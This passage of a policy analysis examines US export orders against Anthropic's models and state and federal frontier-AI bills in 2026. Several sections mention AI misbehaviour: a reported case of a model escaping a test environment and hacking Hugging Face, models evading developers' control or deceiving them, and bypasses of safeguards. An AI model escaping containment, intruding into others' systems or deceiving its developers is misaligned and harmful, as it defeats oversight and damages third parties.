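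Commerce's best reply is that a rival could train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this with its models. If users can reproduce a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to resemble a transfer.

Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. Something is therefore not a release just because it could be used to make a copy with enough work. The analogy is good, though Anthropic's warnings suggest that distillation is a more practical way to copy a model's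 abilities than it implies. Even so, the risk of distillation would support a control on bulk querying more readily than one on every individual user.

BIS had also taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website at the end of June 2026, and the industry widely relied on them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 likewise put no new restrictions on selling access to a model. BIS can change its position, but courts generally expect an agency to explain why it has abandoned a settled one, and Lutnick did not.

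The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. This is modest evidence, because only one chamber had passed the bill by then and Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. If the bill became law, it would resolve the objection that access is not an export, but BIS would still have to show that the model was a controlled item.

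There was also no obvious alternative statute. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that law bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

Based on the arguments so far, the government would have had a good case about foreign employees who handled the weights, but a poor one about ordinary customers.

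### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Only one lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is American, but some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada. Its product relied on Fable 5, and Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

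Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Anthropic did not join the case.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that companies building on American AI would face the threat of "arbitrary disruption" until policymakers set clear rules. The court did not decide whether the order was lawful, so Commerce could send a similar letter on the same legal theory.

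### The government's defense and its critics

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

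No public version of such an evaluation of Fable 5 is known, so outsiders can't check whether it supported a worldwide ban. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters. An order that took two models away from all their users could therefore get less review than a single export licence application.

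Jayapal objected to ad hoc enforcement. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked more generally whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A group of House members had already written to Commerce on 18 June to ask for its legal authorities, evaluation method and plans for future cases (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

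In its statement, Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it objected that a narrow bypass was a poor reason to recall a widely used product. Perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible today, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against treating every bypass as disqualifying, but it leaves open how serious a bypass has to be before the government should act.

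Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's label was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The ruling makes the suspicion about Commerce more reasonable but doesn't confirm it, because it concerned a different department and a different power. The administration blamed the company's conduct, according to the title of Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

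### Whether a voluntary framework became licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary "in name only". It concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But Commerce had shown what could happen to a company that resisted, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a model because officials asked. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* similarly criticizes the administration for choosing a voluntary framework and then, ten days later, bypassing it to use the "least answerable instrument it had".

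Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for this view. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. The official in charge of export controls thus presented those controls as a penalty for not joining a voluntary scheme. The order's disclaimer of licensing does not limit BIS's export powers.

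Still, nothing public suggests that OpenAI would have broken a law by launching GPT-5.6 on schedule. It may have complied partly to stay on good terms with the government, or because it shared some of the concern, though Altman's public complaint suggests it did not want to wait. A licensing system also normally has an application procedure and a standard that applies to everyone. In June and July the government intervened with two companies over three models before agencies had finished the voluntary framework.

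The term "licensing in practice" fits GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI showed the finished model to the government, limited the launch on request and released it widely once officials agreed. It is harder to say whether the term describes the whole system in December 2026, because it is unclear whether developers have waited for approval of their later models. The framework that might answer this was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders did not know which models it covers. If approval has become routine, companies are worse off in one respect than under a formal licensing law, which would usually give them published criteria and a way to appeal.

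### Whether the letters applied a capability class

The June letters did not establish a class of models, because a class needs a criterion that can apply to a model nobody has named. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the term "Covered Models", but only for Anthropic's two products. The letters could still look like the use of a capability-based class, since Commerce acted because of a report about what Fable 5 could do, and nothing suggests that training compute played any part.

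Suppose another American developer had finished a model in mid-June 2026 that was slightly better than Fable 5 at finding software flaws. To learn whether it needed a licence for foreign users, it could have consulted the following:

| Possible source of a criterion | What the developer could have learned |
|---|---|
| Letters to Anthropic | The names of two models, with no test or score |
| 15 CFR 744.22(b) | BIS may act if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence |
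| 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) | The technology must be essential to national security |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies had until August to set a cyber threshold, which would be classified |
| Classification 4E091 | Exporting unpublished weights trained with 10^26 operations needs a licence, but Commerce does not enforce this |

None of these would have answered the question. The developer could have guessed that strong cyber abilities and a known bypass would put it at risk, but not how strong the abilities or how serious the bypass had to be. Looking at existing models would not have helped either. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that Fable found in the demonstration, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. Either Anthropic was wrong about the comparison, or something besides demonstrated ability determined which company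 got a letter.

Commerce's different treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also counts against defining a class of models by capability alone. The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model disregarded safeguards, so it would have given both models the same status. Commerce instead considered who would have access and whether safeguards were in place. That may be a better way to judge how dangerous a release is, but it requires a separate decision for each case.

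The episode is therefore better described as a set of individual orders prompted by the models' capabilities. The Commerce Secretary decided which models to restrict. The orders required a licence before foreigners could be given access, a much heavier burden than the reports required in 2023. This requirement has had no legal force since 30 June 2026. Commerce kept the right to reimpose it, but no later order doing so is known.

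BIS could extend its approach from named models to a defined class by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the export control list, once officials have identified the technical features that concern them. Developers would then know which thresholds matter. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks both a standardized way to evaluate frontier models and remedies proportionate to its findings. A published threshold would help with the evaluation, but BIS would still need a milder response than a worldwide licence requirement when a bypass turned out to be minor.

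## Bills in Congress and state laws that define frontier models

The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic did not include criteria that other developers could use to tell whether their models needed a licence. State laws in California, New York and Illinois define frontier models mainly by training compute and place safety duties on the largest companies that build them. Members of Congress have proposed several federal definitions since September 2025, but Congress has not passed any of the main bills.

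### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers can calculate both figures themselves, so no official has to designate a model.

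SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a short report on the intended uses and restrictions of each new frontier model it releases. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is too dangerous, protect its weights and respond to incidents. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, so SB 53 has no capability threshold that applies to everyone.

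SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. If a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

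New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. New York also uses the 10^26-operation threshold.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is similar in design and probably uses the same compute figure. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can catch a company that publishes a good framework but doesn't follow it, which would be hard for the public or state officials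 to detect from the published documents.

In December 2026, then, only California's duties are in force, and the other two states' duties are about to begin.

### How the state duties differ from the 2023 reports

SB 53 collects different information from the 2023 order and gives most of it to different people.

| | 2023 order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
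| Threshold for biological models | 10^23 operations | None |
| Planned training runs | Developer reports them | No duty |
| Test results | Results of red-team tests, in confidence | Summary of risk assessments, published at release |
| Large computing clusters | Owner reports location and power | No duty |
| Incidents | No specific duty | Report within 15 days |
| Main recipient | Commerce Department | The public, with some reports to state officials |

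Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are the closest match to the federal reports. They can alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but they don't include the underlying tests.

Publication lets researchers, journalists and customers compare frameworks and notice when a company weakens one, which the 2023 scheme did not. But a developer will not publish the details of how its model helped a tester design a pathogen, and SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, public safety and national security. A confidential report to a federal agency could include those details.

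States also have no right to information the federal government keeps secret, including the National Security Agency's cyber benchmark and a model's classified score. A developer that learned its model's score could not lawfully share it with California or New York officials who lacked clearance. A state can require a company to describe its own tests, but it cannot make CAISI share results, use the Defense Production Act to demand information, or control exports of model weights. California can, however, pass incident reports to federal agencies.

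### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), the earliest of the main federal bills, would have the government test the models itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The bill would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue or whether the system is general-purpose.

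The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program that includes classified tests and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and training details. No one could release a covered system, including an open-weight one, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day.

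This is a much heavier duty than the 2023 order imposed, but it does not create a licence that depends on safety. A developer has to participate in the program, but its model does not have to reach a set score. If the department found that a model could help build a weapon, it would give the developer a formal report and could recommend ways to contain the danger. A developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model.

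The sponsors' larger aim was to gather evidence for a permanent system. The Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for federal oversight within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence by its abilities, such as matching or exceeding people at most tasks, but imposes no separate duty based on that definition.

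The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the compute threshold, and the bill would allow a definition based on tested capability. But the replacement would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This would stop an agency from expanding the class on its own, but it would also make an outdated compute threshold very hard to change.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no further action as of June 2026, and no later vote is known.

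### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill with the broadest group of sponsors began as a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026. It ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Trahan decided to do so after Anthropic announced Mythos.

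The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties much like California's. Developers with over $500 million in revenue would publish and follow a safety framework, and developers would report critical incidents within 15 days. The summary gives no compute figure for a frontier model. The draft would also make CAISI a statutory body with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and have it license private organizations to audit the developers.

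In a statement quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the problem. As far as is known, the sponsors never introduced the whole draft as a bill. Instead, they rewrote its frontier provisions as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats.

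#### The definition

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. (The text that the sponsors released prints this as "10✖26", which would literally be 260.) The duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
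| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, commission a yearly audit, report on internal risks every three months |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed organization assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

A company moves to a higher tier only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that had spent $9 billion on a powerful model but earned almost nothing, because it had not yet released a product, would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a framework or report on the risks of using its model internally, although internal use would be the main source of danger.

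The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill requires the under secretary to account for better algorithms and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, which only Congress could do. A dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations would be outside the class, and the under secretary could not add it.

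The definition of catastrophic risk is closer to the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. The risk must be that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition therefore includes all three dangers named in section 3(k), but they determine what developers have to assess rather than which models are in the class.

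The bill would also require more incident reports than California does. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

#### Audits and assessments

Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, which a developer with a weak framework could easily pass. For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to unredacted information would also judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The standard would be whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent assessors could easily disagree about that, because they would have to compare uncertain benefits with a small chance of disaster.

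A developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to submit these documents, but not for rejecting the recommendations. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

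The developer would hire its own assessor, which would give assessors a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill would protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, so the main check on them would be the government's power to revoke their licences.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whether the model was in development, used only inside the company, or on sale. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, and could then ask for a hearing, where the government would have to show its evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to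 prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic received no published reasons and no formal hearing in June, so this would be a clear improvement for developers. It would help them less in getting a quick court decision, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could cover that entire period.

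The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, because Commerce could argue that its reason was instead to stop diversion to foreign military intelligence. A developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was the real reason.

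LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). No committee vote is known to have taken place.

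### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill covers a system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its duties apply to companies that offer such a system as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

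The amount of compute needed to meet a dollar threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If the compute a dollar buys doubles in two years, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026. These figures are rough because cloud prices differ from a developer's own costs, and the bill counts compute for development, which may include more than the final training run. But they show that the definition would gradually exclude models that it would once have covered.

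The Secretary of Homeland Security would, however, have to update the definitions every year and consider what the systems can do, including in cyberattack and weapons design. Of the three compute-based bills, only this one would let an agency redefine the class by capability without going back to Congress.

Covered companies would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop a system from answering, and shut it down. They would have to report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the secretary could order a response in proportion to the incident's severity, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

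The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) gives two events as reasons for the bill. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill does not clearly cover either event. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that the escape did not count, although the government could reply that the test ended when the model reached another company's computers. The government can also order a shutdown only after an incident has occurred, so in Anthropic's case, a newly discovered way around Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have been enough.

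A shutdown requirement also does little about open-weight models, because a developer cannot switch off downloaded copies.

### The state of the bills in December 2026

| Proposal | What puts a model in the class | Who would enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | No compute figure in the sponsors' summary | CAISI, with federal and state attorneys general | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
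| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | General-purpose and more than 10^26 operations | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Introduced in July 2026, no committee vote known |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Compute worth more than $100 million | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July 2026, no committee vote known |

None of these proposals has legal force. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can introduce the same text again in the next Congress, but it would have to go through the whole legislative process again.

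The defense authorization act is the most likely way for a definition to become law quickly, because Congress passes one every year and members attach other measures to it. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 44 to 12 in June, MeriTalk reports. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. It is unclear whether either version defines frontier models.

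The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would let the Secretary of Defense designate a model as frontier because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. A low-compute model with dangerous abilities could therefore qualify. But the bill concerns models that companies supply to the Defense Department, so it would largely not affect developers without a defense contract.

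The defense act for fiscal 2026 is already law. LawAI highlights several of its AI provisions, including a steering committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing models. These provisions concern the Defense Department's own planning and use of AI, and do not create a general class of frontier models with duties for developers.

### The effort to displace state laws

President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws (override them with federal law) before there was any federal frontier law to replace them. The Senate kept a moratorium on such state laws out of the tax and spending package in July 2025. In December, negotiators left a similar measure out of the defense act after what MeriTalk describes as strong resistance from both parties.

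Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and White House advisers to draft a national law for Congress. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can preempt it, an agency can preempt it with a valid regulation if Congress has authorized that, and a court can strike it down. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but the law treats developers inside and outside California alike, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules in 2023. A free-speech challenge to the law's publication requirements might have a better chance. No court is known to have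 struck down any of the three frontier laws.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations, titled the National Policy Framework for AI. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI. On frontier models, it recommended that the government "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The framework is advisory and does not affect any state law.

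Following that advice without adding federal duties would remove the only public compute-based classes that impose safety duties on American developers. That would leave the unenforced export classification 4E091, Treasury's thresholds for investment in Chinese companies, and the voluntary scheme for covered frontier models.

### What the FRONTIER Act would preempt

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have blocked state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where development ends and deployment begins. A rule about testing a chatbot before release, for example, could count as regulating either one.

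The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. These are the central duties of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they are not among the obligations the bill would bar. California might also argue that its existing duties are not "new", which could lead to litigation.

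The preemption clause would leave two gaps. It has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the clause covers existing laws, California would lose its framework requirement when the act passed, up to a year before the federal one began. The clause also protects all AI developers, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require a developer to disclose the catastrophic risks of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the FRONTIER Act would not either.

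State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers for violating the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. States would get more information than under a complete federal takeover, but they could not write stricter rules.

### One national rule or state rules

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that developers need a single standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts it with a "fifty-state patchwork". A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote there. Weapons and cyberattacks are also federal responsibilities. Federal agencies have classified knowledge and specialist testers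 that states lack, so only a federal law could combine public duties with that expertise.

The patchwork of state laws is modest so far. The three states' laws are similar in design, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day one. The largest developers, which bear most of the duties, have the resources to track the differences. The patchwork argument would be stronger if many more states acted or if two states made incompatible demands, such as one requiring a company to publish information that the other required it to keep secret.

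The main argument for state action is that states have already acted. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that a moratorium or preemption would be "detrimental" (Clarke, 2025, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). State laws also let legislators compare approaches. Illinois's audits will produce evidence about whether auditing works, which Congress could use in a national law but would not have if it froze state rules first.

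But state laws cannot determine how the federal government uses its powers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It calls the FRONTIER and Kill Switch acts "early attempts" at this. No state could have given Anthropic those protections in June or ordered the Commerce Department to explain its decision.

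A national law is therefore better in the long term if it keeps at least the duties that states already impose. Congress could avoid most of the loss by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin and applying it only to developers that have those duties. It could also let the Commerce Department lower the compute threshold or add a model because of its tested abilities. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor California's law allows an agency to do either on its own.
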